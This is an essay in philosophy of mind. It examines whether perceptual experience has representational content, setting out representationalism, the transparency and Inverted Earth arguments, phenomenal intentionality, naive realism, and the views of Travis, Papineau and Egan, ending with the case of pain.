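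Usage matters much more if content depends on how people ascribe it. According to Stich's similarity account, a belief report compares the believer with the speaker, so differences between speakers can affect whether the report is true. An interpretivist also has to say whose standards of interpretation count. If American and Chinese interpreters systematically assign different referents to John's words, and both interpretations make equally good sense of everything he does, there may be no further fact about which man he has in mind. But this conclusion depends on interpretivism as well as the data, and a realist can reject interpretivism.

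The experiments do weaken some arguments *for* particular views. Philosophers who defend a theory of reference because it matches their intuitions need a reason to trust those intuitions over other people's. *Against Arguments from Reference* (2009), by the same team as the 2004 experiment, extends this worry to arguments that use a theory of reference to draw other conclusions, such as whether beliefs exist. Similarly, the fact that neuroscientists constantly talk about representations is not enough to establish realism. Cao says that philosophers do reason this way, and Favela and Machery's results suggest that the scientists' own commitments are too weak to support the inference.

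A more direct test of Egan's view would keep the brain response the same and vary what researchers are asked to explain. One group might explain how a toad tells a worm from a square, and another how it gets enough to eat. If the first group said that the toad's neurons represent a shape and the second said that they represent food, this would support Egan's account of scientific practice.

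## What experience is directed at if it has representational content

What researchers say about a toad's neurons doesn't settle what the neurons represent. Anna's experience seems a better place to look for content. When she looks at a tomato, it looks red and round to her, and she knows this without asking anyone. If her experience presents the tomato as red and round, it has content that can be accurate or inaccurate, just as a belief can be true or false. Many philosophers think this content also explains what it is like for her to see the tomato.

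Suppose a camera flash leaves Anna with a green after-image that seems to hang in front of a white wall. Nothing in the room is green, and presumably nothing in her brain is either. Bertrand Russell would have said that she is aware of a *sense-datum*, a non-physical item that really is green. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness* (2000) traces a different answer to work by Everett Hall, Elizabeth Anscombe and Jaakko Hintikka in the 1960s. On this view, Anna's experience *represents* a green patch in front of the wall. The experience is inaccurate because there is no such patch, but it can still represent one, just as a person can believe in unicorns even though none exist.

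*Representationalism about experience* is the view that an experience's content fixes its *phenomenal character*, which is what it is like to have the experience. If this is right, two experiences can't differ in character unless they also differ in content. Many objections are proposed counterexamples, in which two experiences differ in character but have the same content.

### Sights, touches, pains and moods

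The most modest version of the view compares experiences within a single sense. Suppose Anna sees two trees of the same height, one further away. They look equally tall, yet the nearer one takes up more of her visual field. Christopher Peacocke argued in 1983 that nothing in the content of such an experience corresponds to this difference in character. Michael Tye replies that her experience also represents the angle each tree takes up from where she stands, which is larger for the nearer tree. Tye's reply seems right, since the angle is a real feature of the scene that she could get wrong.

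A square divided into nine smaller squares is a harder case for representationalism. Without moving her eyes, Anna can see the four corner squares and the centre one as prominent, and then the other four instead. The grid doesn't seem to have changed. A representationalist could say that the prominent squares look slightly nearer, or that prominence is itself a property that her experience represents them as having. But if any change in what an experience is like can count as a new represented property, the view risks becoming true by definition.

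A stronger version compares experiences across the senses. Anna can see that a coin is round, or feel that it is round with her eyes shut, but the two experiences are very different. Tye attributes differences between the senses to content. Sight also presents the coin's colour, for example, and touch presents its temperature. William Lycan attributes the differences to the functions that sight and touch have in the mind. Everyone in this debate needs some condition for experience besides content, because the written word "red" represents red but has no experience. Tye requires the representational state to be non-conceptual and "poised", while Dretske requires it to belong to a sensory system.

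The most ambitious version covers pains and moods as well. A stabbing pain in the foot plausibly represents some disorder in the foot. Elation might represent one's surroundings as beautiful and exciting, and free-floating anxiety might represent that something bad is about to happen. But these contents seem to explain little of what the states feel like. Anna, for example, can calmly judge that something bad is about to happen. Lycan therefore separates a pain's sensory quality from its awfulness. People on morphine, for instance, can still feel the throbbing but no longer mind it. He explains the awfulness by what the pain makes people want and do, which means giving up the claim that content explains everything about how a pain feels.

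### The transparency argument

The best-known argument for representationalism comes from Gilbert Harman (1990), and Tye has defended it at length. With the steps that Harman left unstated, it goes roughly like this:

1. When Anna looks at a tree and tries to attend to her experience, she finds only features of the tree, including how it looks from where she is standing.
2. If her experience had other features that contributed to its character, she could find them by attending to it.
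3. So only the features that her experience presents contribute to its character.
4. The same is true when nothing real has those features. If she sees one tomato and hallucinates another just like it beside the first, the red she is aware of is the same in both places.
5. So the character of her experience depends on what it represents, whether or not the thing exists.

Some critics reject premise 1. If Anna takes off her glasses, the tree looks blurred, but it doesn't look like a tree with fuzzy edges, so the blur seems to belong to her experience. Tye replies that her experience contains less information about where the edges are, whereas an experience of a blurred painting represents fuzzy edges and places them exactly. Block claims that he can also attend to "mental paint", the features of an experience that enable it to represent, as a gallery visitor can attend to brushstrokes instead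 of the scene. Tye reports that he has looked for mental paint and found none. It is hard to know how to settle this disagreement. Amy Kind points out that there are weaker forms of transparency, such as the claim that it is very *difficult* to attend to anything except the tree. This claim is easier to believe, but it doesn't support step 3.

Premise 2 has received less attention, though it is no more obvious. Processing in Anna's brain might shape what an experience is like without showing up as a separate feature when she introspects.

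Naive realists, who think that seeing a tree is a direct relation to the tree, can accept steps 1 to 3. They reject step 4 because they deny that the hallucinated tomato and the real one appear to Anna in the same way for the same reason.

Alex Byrne tries to avoid relying on transparency. If the character of Anna's experience changed, and her memory was good, she would notice. He argues that she could notice only if the world seemed different to her, and that the way the world seems is the content of her experience. Block answers that "seems" is ambiguous. It can mean how an experience represents things or what the experience is like, and Byrne's argument assumes that the two always change together.

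### What a hallucination presents

Suppose Anna sees a tomato and the next day hallucinates one exactly like it. Representationalists say the two experiences have the same character because they have the same content, and only the hallucination lacks a real object. *Perceptual Experience* (Hill 2022), a recent defence of the view, accepts that a perceived object may be hallucinatory. But Anna seems to be faced with something red and round on the second day too, and representationalists disagree about what it is.

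One candidate is a *proposition*, such as that there is something red and round on the table. Propositions exist whether or not they are true, so Anna's experience can be directed at this one on both days. The proposition can't be about a particular tomato, because there isn't one on the second day. But this makes it too easy for her hallucination to be accurate, since the proposition is true if someone happens to have put a real tomato exactly where she hallucinates one, even though she still isn't seeing that tomato. Content alone therefore doesn't explain what it is to see a particular thing, and presumably a causal link is also needed.

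Propositions are also the contents of beliefs. People can believe contradictory things, but a surface can't look both round and square. Adam Pautz asks why experience should be limited in this way if it is just another state with a proposition as its content. Jeff Speaks suggests that the limit may only reflect how our senses happen to work.

A second candidate is a cluster of *properties*, redness and roundness, which nothing on the table has. Pautz supports a view of this kind with another example, in which someone hallucinates a red ellipse, an orange circle and a green square, having never come across any of these colours or shapes before. They can now think that red is more like orange than like green. This is easy to explain if the hallucination made them aware of the colours themselves. But Anna seems to be aware of a red thing in a definite place, and redness isn't a red thing, just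 as heaviness isn't a heavy thing. The view also requires properties to exist even if nothing has ever had them.

The third candidate, a *non-existent tomato*, fits Anna's experience best. The red she is aware of is the red of that tomato. Brian Loar objected that a merely intentional lemon is nothing at all, so it can't resemble a real one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that non-existence is a problem for everyone, since everyone has to make sense of thoughts about Pegasus. This reply isn't quite enough, because explaining how two experiences match by saying that a non-existent tomato is red takes more than allowing thoughts about Pegasus.

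Uriah Kriegel thinks the search for a candidate is a mistake. Like Crane, he concludes from thoughts about things that don't exist that representing isn't a relation. Someone who thinks about Bigfoot seems to be thinking about a large hairy animal, which counts against keeping the relation by making its object an abstract entity. On Kriegel's view, a form of adverbialism, Anna represents in a certain *way*, and there is no further item for her to be related to. Bourget and Mendelovici, in *Is Intentionality a Relation?*, compare a view like this with views on which intentionality relates people to ordinary objects or to abstract ones.

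Properties seem to require the fewest extra assumptions of the candidates that keep the relation, because anyone who chooses the proposition also needs redness and roundness to say what the proposition is. But a naturalist then has to explain how a state of Anna's brain comes to represent redness.

### Character that depends on the outside world

Dretske and Tye explain representation by combining covariance with normal conditions or function. Very roughly, Anna's state represents red because red things cause it when her visual system is working normally in surroundings that suit it. They take red to be a physical property of surfaces, a way of reflecting light. Pautz's *How Can Brains in Vats Experience a Spatial World?* calls this combination *tracking representationalism*. On this view, to find out what an experience of red essentially is, you would examine the tomato's surface, not Anna's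 neurons. Tye concludes that "phenomenal character is in the world".

Shape best supports this. Anna couldn't have exactly the experience she has of the tomato unless it presented something round, yet nothing in her head needs to be round. A tracking theorist can say that the experience presents roundness rather than squareness because round things normally cause it. If this explanation works for shape, it would be tidier if it worked for colour too.

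But what a state tracks depends on its history and surroundings, so on this view character depends on them too. Versions that appeal to selection imply that Swampman starts out with no experiences. Pautz imagines part of a brain that pops into existence in an empty universe and, for five minutes, happens to be in the same state as Anna's brain when she looks at a tomato. It tracks nothing, so on the tracking view it has no experience of a tomato. *Internalists* about experience, who hold that a subject's internal state fixes the character of their experience, say it has exactly the experience Anna has.

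### Inverted Earth

Block devised a case in 1990 that is supposed to decide the matter. Inverted Earth is just like our planet except that everything has the opposite colour. The sky is yellow and tomatoes are green, but people there call the sky "blue", because their colour words have switched meanings too. Scientists knock Anna out, fit her with lenses that invert colours, repaint her skin and hair to match the locals and take her there. When she wakes up and looks at the yellow sky, her brain responds as it did to the blue one at home, and she notices nothing. Block's argument is:

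1. After enough time on Inverted Earth, the state that Anna is in when she looks at the sky represents yellow.
2. The character of her experience of the sky hasn't changed.
3. So content can change while character stays the same, and representationalism is false.

Whether premise 1 is true depends on which natural facts determine content:

| What determines the content | Content when she arrives | Content after fifty years |
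|---|---|---|
| What the state covaries with now | *yellow* | *yellow* |
| What selection favoured the visual system for responding to | *blue* | *blue* |
| What learning has stabilised | *blue* | *yellow* |

A representationalist who relies on natural selection can therefore reject premise 1, but must then accept that Anna is wrong about the colour of the sky for fifty years, even though this error never leads her to make a practical mistake. Block can accept that the meanings of her words change sooner, since they depend on the people she talks to, but his argument requires the content of her visual experience to change.

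Dretske, Tye and Lycan defend representationalism by denying premise 2, arguing that the character of her experience could change without her noticing. Block objects that she remembers how the sky used to look and has no reason to doubt her memory. Lycan and Tye reply that the content of her memories has shifted too, so when she thinks "The sky is as blue as ever", she is misremembering the old sky as yellow. Their reply is consistent, but the change is hard to imagine. If the sky gradually went from looking blue to looking yellow, we might expect it to look green on the way. The usual answer is that a belief about blue wouldn't become a belief about green before becoming one about yellow either. But a belief might be partly about each colour for a while, and it is less clear what an experience divided between them would be like.

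As a compromise, David Chalmers proposes that experiences may also have a content that includes the way a colour appears. This content could stay the same when Anna moves.

The argument's main weakness is its support for premise 2. As Pautz points out, Block assumes that character depends only on the brain, which Dretske and Tye deny. An internalist needs independent evidence for that assumption.

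### Colours, sounds and smells that don't line up

Pautz thinks the sciences of perception provide it. Blue looks more like purple than like green. But in how they reflect light, blue things are no more like purple things than like green ones, and if anything they are more like the green ones. In a visual area of the brain called V4, however, the pattern of activity for blue is closer to the pattern for purple. When researchers arranged the patterns by similarity, the patterns formed a circle like the colour wheel. According to Pautz, experiences of sound, smell and taste also match brain activity better than they match the properties that cause them.

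Loudness is a simple example. A sound has to be about ten times as intense to seem twice as loud, so sounds with intensities of 1, 10 and 100 have loudnesses of about 1, 2 and 4. Pain is similar. The strength, size and duration of a stimulus affect neurons' firing rates in a complicated way, but how much it hurts is closely proportional to those rates.

Smell has attracted the most research. Gottfried, Winston and Dolan (2006) observe in *Dissociable Codes of Odor Quality and Odorant Structure in Human Piriform Cortex* that a century of work had found no systematic connection between a molecule's structure and its smell. For example, according to *What Does the Human Olfactory System Do*, molecules from five structural classes all smell musky, while their mirror images, which have the same atoms and bonds, don't.

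*Converging prefrontal pathways support associative and perceptual features of conditioned stimuli* reports an experiment in which 15 people smelled two minty and two citrus odours while a scanner recorded their brain activity. One odour of each kind signalled a reward. The researchers trained a computer program to tell mint from citrus using the brain's responses to the rewarded pair, then tested it on the unrewarded pair, and vice versa. Because the test odours were always new to the program, it could succeed only if the two minty odours produced similar patterns of brain activity and the two citrus odours did too. It did better than chance in the piriform cortex, the main smell area (*t* = 4.60 with 14 degrees of freedom, *P* = 0.007 after correction for the number of places tested).

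So this part of the brain groups smells as people do. This result doesn't by itself show that brain activity matches how things smell better than the molecules do, because the two minty odours may have shared a chemical feature. Gottfried and colleagues addressed this by varying quality and structure separately. People took pairs of sniffs that differed in quality (lemon-like or vegetable-like) or in chemical type (alcohol or aldehyde). The researchers looked for a weaker response to the second sniff, which is a sign that the brain treats two odours as alike. They found separate codes for quality and structure. This helps Pautz, since one code follows how things smell rather than what they are made of. But it also means that only some of the brain's activity matches how things smell, and that researchers need people's reports to tell which.

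Tracking theorists have two main replies. One is that we have picked the wrong external property. Perhaps loudness experiences represent intensity raised to the power of 0.3, which doubles whenever intensity increases tenfold. But then theorists must explain why they represent that quantity and not intensity itself, and the obvious explanation is that it corresponds to how ears and brains respond. The other reply is that experience exaggerates some similarities, for example by representing blue as more like purple than it is. This is consistent with the claim that content fixes character, but it is hard to reconcile with tracking, because a similarity that doesn't exist outside the head can't normally cause anything. A theory on which brain states represent whatever shares their structure has a similar problem, since the colour wheel in V4 doesn't share its structure with the ways surfaces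 reflect light.

None of this refutes representationalism as such. In *Sensory awareness is not a wide physical relation*, Pautz (2006) accepts that experience has a special kind of intentionality and argues that this intentionality is internally determined. He thinks the colours we experience are simple qualities that no physical object has. On this view, Anna's experience of a ripe tomato always misrepresents its colour, even in perfect light.

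### Starting from consciousness

If a brain that tracks nothing can have Anna's experience, and having that experience is enough to represent something round, then Dretske and Tye may have the order of explanation wrong. They explain an experience's phenomenal character by its content, and its content by tracking. Supporters of *phenomenal intentionality* hold that an experience has its content because of its phenomenal character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) describes the central version of this view as the claim that all other intentionality depends at least partly on phenomenal intentionality.

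Loar argued that experiences are directed at things because of what it is like to have them, while the environment helps determine which real things, if any, they refer to. He imagined a brain in a vat that receives the same stimulation from a computer as a normal brain gets from its body. The brain seems to itself to be lying on a beach with a cold drink, and intuitively, we would say it believes this, even though there has never been a beach in its surroundings. Robert Wilson replied that only people who already accept an internalist theory will trust this intuition.

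Terence Horgan and John Tienson gave a more systematic argument in 2002. They claim that when Anna sees a red pen on a table, she can't separate what the experience is like from the fact that it presents a pen at a certain distance in a room. They conclude that another creature whose experiences had always been exactly like hers would share many of her perceptual contents. It would therefore share the beliefs that go directly with perception and, through those beliefs, many of her others.

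This argument shows at most that character and content occur together. Brie Gertler makes this point against a related argument by Charles Siewert. Even if they always do, content might produce character, as Dretske and Tye suppose. Supporters of phenomenal intentionality therefore need evidence that tracking and function can't give experiences and thoughts their contents.

Their main argument of this kind uses Quine's rabbits:

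1. Anna's thought is definitely about rabbits, not undetached rabbit parts.
2. Her causal history, behaviour and brain processes fit both contents equally well.
3. What it is like to think about rabbits differs from what it is like to think about undetached rabbit parts.
4. So the character of her thought gives it a definite content, which the physical facts can't do.

The same reasoning applies to whether Anna means plus or quus. Horgan and Tienson defend premise 3 with the sentence "Visiting relatives can be boring". Anna can read it as being about making visits or about having visitors, and each reading seems different to her although the words in her mind are the same. Critics suspect that the difference lies in the images that come with each reading. Wilson tried the experiment on himself by thinking that George Bush was president, and he had images of a speech on CNN. When he had the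 same thought a little later, nothing comparable happened.

Even if premise 3 is true, it may not be enough. A difference in how two thoughts feel doesn't show which of them is about rabbits, and Kripke had already rejected the idea that a special feeling could determine what someone means. Premise 2 also commits the argument to dualism. If the physical facts don't determine the content of Anna's thought but its character does, then the physical facts don't determine its character either. This is why Pautz, who is sympathetic to phenomenal intentionality, doesn't use the argument.

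He and Angela Mendelovici prefer to argue from *mismatch*. Tracking theories predict that an experience of red represents a disposition to reflect certain wavelengths, but Anna's experience seems to present a simple quality, as we should expect if character determines content. Woodward combines the two arguments, claiming that theories that appeal only to a state's role inside the mind can't explain why its content is definite, and that adding tracking to make it definite gives the wrong content. A tracking theorist can answer that people may represent a property without knowing its nature, as everyone who thought about water before 1750 represented H₂O. This is a good answer for thoughts about water but less convincing for colour experience, which not only leaves out the details of reflectances but also presents similarities between colours that don't match the similarities between reflectances.

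### Beliefs that nobody is thinking about

When Anna is fast asleep, she still believes that Salzburg has a castle. There is nothing it is like for her to believe this, so the belief seems to have content without character. Early stages of visual processing, which scientists describe as representing edges, raise the same problem.

Supporters of phenomenal intentionality disagree about unconscious beliefs. Searle holds that the sleeping Anna's belief gets its content from her disposition to have the corresponding conscious thought. Peacocke objects with the example of a man who sincerely thinks women and men are equally able but regularly treats women as less able. We would say he has unconscious sexist beliefs, yet his conscious thoughts are all egalitarian.

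Kriegel says that an unconscious state has whatever content an ideally rational interpreter would ascribe to it. He is therefore a realist about the content of experience and an interpretivist about everything else. His view avoids the regress that threatened interpretivism, because the interpreter's conscious thoughts have content without being interpreted. But it still faces the problem of Ella, whom two interpreters understood differently and equally well.

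Mendelovici takes the strictest view, that only states with phenomenal character are really intentional. She also thinks most thoughts have rather little of it, so a thought about democracy has much less genuine content than we suppose, though she allows that it represents more in a derived sense. She agrees with scientists that it is useful to treat states in early vision *as if* they represented edges. This is close to Egan's position, so someone can be a realist about the content of experience and still accept a deflationary view of most of what neuroscientists call representation.

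The other main objection is that we don't know what consciousness is. Naturalists wanted to explain aboutness in terms of something better understood, and few people think phenomenal character qualifies. *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality* (2023) reports that David Bourget and Mendelovici require a theory to show that its proposed basis is *sufficient* for intentionality. Phenomenal character does well on this test, since it is hard to conceive of an experience of red that doesn't present red. The article adds that a theory should explain how a mental state can be directed at something false. It isn't obvious how the way an experience feels could set conditions that the world might fail to meet.

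Pautz imagines a brain in an empty universe. If internalists are right, it has an experience that would be accurate only if something round were present, so it stands in some relation to the property of being round. But it has never interacted with anything round, nothing selected it for detecting round things, and it has no body to pick one up with. None of the relations in the naturalistic theories holds, so representing must be a relation that we can't reduce to any of them. Pautz accepts this, but suggests that brain states still *ground* the relation, so that a subject represents roundness because it is in a certain neural state. He admits that the connection looks arbitrary. Nothing about the neural pattern by itself explains why it should present something round rather than something square, whereas Dretske and Tye can at least point to all the round things that have caused it.

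## What experience is directed at if content is denied or deflated

The puzzle about Pautz's brain in an empty universe disappears if experiences don't have content as part of their nature. But then we need another explanation of why seeing a tomato seems to put Anna in touch with it, and of what happens when there is no tomato.

### Naive realism

Naive realists hold that when Anna sees a tomato, her experience is directed at the tomato simply because the tomato itself is part of the experience. French and Phillips (2023), in *Naïve Realism, the Slightest Philosophy, and the Slightest Science*, compare an experience with a car crash. A car and a wall are constituents of the crash, which couldn't have happened without them. In the same way, Anna couldn't have had this very experience without the tomato. On this view, what the experience is like for her depends on the tomato's own redness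 and roundness, not on a representation of them.

David Hume thought that everyone starts out believing something like this and that a little philosophy refutes it. A table seems to shrink as we walk away from it, but the real table stays the same size, so he concluded that we see only an image of it. Modern critics use similar cases, such as a red car that looks orange under a street lamp. If the experience got its character only from the car's colour, the car would look red.

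Naive realists reply that the circumstances in which someone sees a thing also affect what the experience is like. John Campbell describes seeing as a relation between a person, an object and a standpoint. Bill Brewer gives the example of a piece of white chalk that looks red in unusual lighting because, in that light, it is visually similar to standard examples of red chalk. If Anna concludes that the chalk *is* red, the mistake is in her judgement.

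Hallucination is harder to explain, because there is no object to be part of the experience. Most naive realists say that seeing and hallucinating are different kinds of experience, even when nobody could tell them apart from the inside. This is called *disjunctivism*. A bar of soap can look exactly like a lemon without being the same kind of thing. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Perception* sets out an argument that this isn't enough:

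1. When Anna sees a tomato, her brain is in a certain state.
2. A scientist could produce the same brain state with no tomato there, and Anna would hallucinate one.
3. The hallucination requires nothing except that brain state. So whatever kind of experience it is, Anna also has an experience of that kind when she really sees a tomato.
4. That kind of experience is enough to explain what hallucinating is like for her.
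5. So it is also enough to explain what seeing is like for her, and the tomato's being part of her experience explains nothing.

M. G. F. Martin accepts step 3 but blocks the conclusion by saying very little about what a hallucination is. On his view, all we can say about Anna's hallucination is that she can't tell by introspection that she isn't seeing a tomato. This is also trivially true when she is seeing one. But this fact explains what a hallucination is like only by comparing it with seeing, so it can't make seeing redundant. Similarly, shops accept a good forgery because they can't tell it from a real banknote, but that doesn't mean being real has nothing to do with why they accept real banknotes.

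Martin's reply is consistent, but it doesn't explain why Anna can't tell the two experiences apart. A representationalist can say that they have the same content, whereas Martin has to treat her inability as basic. He also has to accept that her hallucination isn't directed at anything, however strongly it seems to her that it is.

Papineau (2023), in *Précis of The Metaphysics of Sensory Experience*, raises other objections to naive realism. Anna may see a star that burned out long ago, and it is hard to understand how a star that no longer exists can be part of her current experience. Another objection is that similarities between experiences seem to match similarities in the brain better than similarities between the objects, as Pautz argued about blue and purple. Naive realists can reply that the perceiver's visual system affects how she is in contact with colours. But the more of an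 experience's character they explain this way, the less of it the objects explain.

Tyler Burge thinks the science of vision refutes naive realism, because it explains seeing by representations that the visual system constructs. French and Phillips answer that these representations may belong to the processing that causes and supports an experience without being the experience itself. A naive realist can therefore accept all of Marr's theory of edge detection. Naive realism is a view about conscious experience, so someone who holds it can be either a realist or a deflationist about content in the brain.

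### Travis on looks

Charles Travis (2004), in *The Silence of the Senses*, argues that perceptual experience doesn't represent anything as being so. Seeing puts things in front of people, who then make judgements about them, and only the judgements can be true or false. Keith Wilson (2018), in *Are the Senses Silent?*, reconstructs one of the arguments roughly like this:

1. If Anna's visual experience represented things as being a certain way, she could recognise which way from how things look to her.
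2. In one sense, how a thing looks is a matter of what it resembles. A lemon looks like a wax lemon, a lemon-shaped bar of soap and a hollow lemon skin, and each of them looks like a lemon. Looks of this kind fit many different accuracy conditions.
3. In another sense, how things look is a matter of what the scene suggests. This can select one condition, but it depends on what Anna already believes.
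4. No other kind of look is both purely visual and specific enough to select one condition.
5. So her experience doesn't represent things as being any particular way.

Suppose Anna sees a yellow object on a kitchen table, and it looks to her as if it is a lemon. If she saw an object just like it on a shelf in a chemist's shop, it might look to her as if it was a bar of soap. Travis counts this difference as part of her judgement because it comes from what she expects to find in each place.

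This resembles the problem of the frog, whose state could mean *food*, *fly* or *small dark thing*. But Travis applies it to conscious experience, whose content was supposed to be obvious.

Representationalists could say that Anna's experience represents only that something has a lemonish look. The wax lemon has that look too, so her experience of it would be accurate. But then her experience would hardly ever be wrong, and she would learn little from it about what is in front of her. Alex Byrne and others prefer to reject premise 4. They think there are basic looks, such as looking blue or looking triangular, that don't depend on comparison or belief. Wilson replies that the same difficulty arises for these. A white wall in blue light looks blue, and a pyramid seen face-on looks triangular. Philosophers still dispute whether looking blue is just a matter of resembling blue things, and Wilson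 considers the dispute a stand-off.

Premise 1 seems easier to reject. Millikan's frog doesn't have to recognise what its state means, and Dretske and Tye already accept that the content of Anna's experience could change on Inverted Earth without her noticing. But if Anna can't tell what her experience represents just by having it, that content is a less plausible explanation of what the experience is like for her. The argument is therefore a stronger objection to representationalism about experience than to the claim that perceptual states have content of some sort.

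### Papineau: "it's all paint"

Papineau thinks experience consists only of what Block calls mental paint. On Papineau's view, what it is like for Anna to see a tomato is an intrinsic property of Anna, which she could have had even if tomatoes had never existed.

Papineau doesn't deny that Anna's experience represents a tomato. As a teleosemanticist, he thinks that states acquire content from their connections with the world, and experiences have many such connections. But he compares an experience with the sentence "Elvis once visited Paris". The sentence is about Elvis, but the same marks on paper could have meant something else or nothing. Similarly, Anna's experience could have felt exactly as it does while representing something different. Papineau can therefore accept both premises of Block's argument about Inverted Earth, that the content of experience changes and that its character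 stays the same, just as a word can change its meaning without changing its spelling.

In *Responses to Mendelovici, Pautz, and Byrne* (2023), he repeats his main argument:

1. When someone has a conscious experience, this is a concrete fact with causes and effects.
2. When something represents, this is a relation to something abstract, such as a condition that may never hold, and such a relation can't be a cause or an effect.
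3. So having a conscious experience isn't the same thing as representing something.

Pautz rejects premise 2. He doubts that representing has to involve abstract things, and adds that a property can make a causal difference if it depends on physical properties in the right way. Papineau answers that no science has found a cause that consists in a relation to something abstract. A mass of 5 kilograms can break a shelf, but the number 5 plays no part in breaking it. Pautz could reply that representing, like mass, is a concrete property that we merely describe by mentioning something abstract.

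Pautz also objects that nobody could say what it is to experience a moving orange without using words like "round". Papineau denies that any part of the experience is round, and thinks that calling it round is less natural than it seems. If Anna sees a box behind an orange, few people would say that the box part of her *experience* is further away than the orange part. But this example doesn't refute Pautz, who claims only that the experience *represents* something round.

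Papineau still has to explain why experience seems to point beyond itself. He observes that it contains stable clusters of features, which he calls *quasi-objects*. When Anna walks round a tomato, one of these clusters changes smoothly and predictably, as if it were a thing. The cluster can't be the tomato, because it certainly exists whenever she has the experience and the tomato may not. But it is tempting to identify the two, and Papineau thinks the directedness that Loar and Mendelovici find in experience is only this temptation. He agrees with Mendelovici that a brain in a vat seems to be mistaken about its surroundings, but he doesn't see how the feel of its experience could by itself determine what the world would have to be like for the experience to be accurate.

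### Egan: sorting experiences by their usual causes

Egan calls her view *external sortalism*. It develops *adverbialism*, which C. J. Ducasse proposed in 1942 as an alternative to sense-data. Adverbialists say that someone who has an experience of red is sensing in a certain way, "redly". On this view, the experience doesn't relate them to a red item, or even to the property of being red, just as walking slowly doesn't relate someone to an object called slowness.

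In *The Structure of Perceptual Experience*, a chapter of her book, Egan explains ways of sensing in terms of their usual causes. Anna has an experience of a red square if and only if her experience is of the type a normal person would have when facing a red square in good light with open eyes. "Of a red square" names the type of experience, as "sunburn" names a type of burn. The phrase doesn't relate Anna to a square, and she can have an experience of this type when there is no square in the room.

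We can think of this as a mapping. Let *f* take each visible situation to the type of experience that a normal person would have in it. The mapping preserves structure:

- If situation *a* is more like *b* than *c* in some visible respect, then *f*(*a*) is more like *f*(*b*) than *f*(*c*) in the corresponding respect. In colour, a man's black shirt is more like a toddler's navy one than like another man's pink one. In size, it is more like the pink one. The experiences of the three shirts are alike and different in the same pattern.
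- If every situation of one kind is also of another kind, the same is true of the experiences. Every scarlet car is a red car, so every experience of a scarlet car is an experience of a red car.

This lets people reason about experiences by reasoning about things. Anna has never seen a pink elephant, but she knows about elephants and pink things, so she can work out roughly what seeing one would be like. Egan compares this with using numbers to reason about temperatures.

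Frank Jackson raised the best-known objection to adverbialism in 1975. Suppose Anna sees a red square and a green circle. The simplest adverbial theory gives the same description of this experience as of an experience of a red circle and a green square:

| Anna is facing | Simple adverbialism | Egan |
|---|---|---|
| A red square and a green circle | She senses redly, squarely, greenly and circularly | She has the type of experience normal for facing a red square and a green circle |
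| A red circle and a green square | She senses redly, squarely, greenly and circularly | She has the type of experience normal for facing a red circle and a green square |

Egan has a good reply to Jackson. She doesn't build experiences out of separate ways of sensing, so she doesn't have to explain how those ways combine. In the world, the redness already belongs to the square, and two different situations give two different types of experience. The same answer works for relations, such as a red thing's being to the right of a blue one. It also explains why an experience of a red square must be an experience of something red.

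Egan argues that children learn to classify things before they can classify experiences, so it is not circular to sort experiences by things that we know only through experience. In a study by John Flavell and colleagues, children saw a red car, first directly and then through a filter that made it look black. Three-year-olds said the car was black, while six-year-olds said it was still red. Even at six or seven, children found it hard to talk about how things look as opposed to how they are.

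The study supports Egan's account of how people learn to describe experiences, but the circle is harder to avoid in the mapping itself. Because of Pautz's point about blue and purple, the mapping fails if it starts from the physical properties of surfaces. Egan says it starts from the world *as we perceive it*, where blue is like purple. But surfaces presumably count as alike there because they look alike to us. The similarities between experiences would then explain the similarities between things, even if children learn about the similarities between things first.

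When Anna asks whether there really is a tomato in front of her, Egan allows her to use the same description as an accuracy condition. Her experience is of the tomato type, and it is accurate if a tomato is causing it now. For Egan, this content is a gloss that people add because they want to know which experiences to trust. Egan also thinks that a single experience can be accurate or inaccurate only because it belongs to a system of experiences that has the same structure as the visible world. Defenders of structural representation say something similar about maps, and they would ask why a match that makes people generally reliable isn't already a substantial form of representation.

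Orlandi finds the account surprisingly compelling but complains that it doesn't explain what an experience *is*. J. J. C. Smart gave a similar analysis of after-images in 1959. He said that someone who has a red after-image is undergoing what they would undergo if they were seeing something red, and he deliberately left open what they undergo. A naive realist or a representationalist could add their own answer and still accept everything Egan says about sorting.

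Egan answers that no philosophical theory explains why tomatoes look the way they do and not the way grass does. She is right, but Orlandi's point still counts against her denial that content determines character. If she takes no position on what makes two experiences alike, she can't rule out that they are alike because they represent the same thing. Her account shows that we can classify experiences without supposing that content is essential to them, but it doesn't show that content is inessential.

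Another objection to adverbialism is that it doesn't account for the sense of being aware of an *object*. As Panayot Butchvarov pointed out, carbon monoxide can cause a headache, but having the headache doesn't make someone conscious of the gas. Egan can reply that people describe an experience by describing its usual cause, so they end up describing a tomato when they try to say what seeing one is like. This explains how they talk, but it is less clear that it explains why a tomato seems to be present to someone who sees it, while the gas doesn't seem present to someone with the headache.

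### Pain, and what suffering is of

Suppose Anna sprains her ankle. Representationalists have proposed that her pain represents that the ankle has tissue damage or, less specifically, that something is wrong with it. Colin Klein thinks the pain's content is instead a command, such as *don't put weight on this foot*. Unlike the first two contents, a command can't be true or false, only obeyed or disobeyed.

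Egan asks what could settle which of them is right. Neuroscientists might find states in the nervous system that track damage, but the disputed content is one Anna is supposed to know just by being in pain, and introspection doesn't seem to favour one proposal over another. Egan suggests that each is a gloss on part of what the pain does. "There is tissue damage" emphasises the pain's usual cause, while "Don't put weight on it" emphasises the further pain and injury that will follow if Anna walks on the foot.

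It is easier to explain why pain makes people act if its content is a command than if it is a report of damage, but neither content explains why pain hurts. Anna could read in a medical report that her ligament is torn, or hear a doctor tell her to stay off the foot, and neither message would hurt. Representationalists can appeal to their further conditions on experience to explain the hurt, but that leaves less of it for content to explain.

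Egan starts from pain and argues for a more general conclusion. Byrne and Lycan think it would be arbitrary to say that content fixes the character of some experiences and not others. If they are right, and content doesn't fix the character of pain, then it doesn't fix the character of seeing either. This argument depends on the claim that all experiences must be treated alike. A representationalist could reply that seeing presents a scene in far more detail than a pain in the ankle presents the ankle, and give a different account of pain.

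The choice makes a difference when a pain outlasts its cause. Suppose Anna's ankle has healed completely but still hurts:

- If the pain represents damage, it is false. Her suffering is about an injury that no longer exists.
- If it is a command, it isn't false, but there is no longer any good reason to obey it.
- If its content is a gloss, the right description depends on why we are asking. A doctor looking for a cause may call the pain a false alarm. A physiotherapist may care more about how it keeps her from walking.
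- If Papineau is right, the hurting is one thing and what it represents is another. The same hurting could have represented something else.

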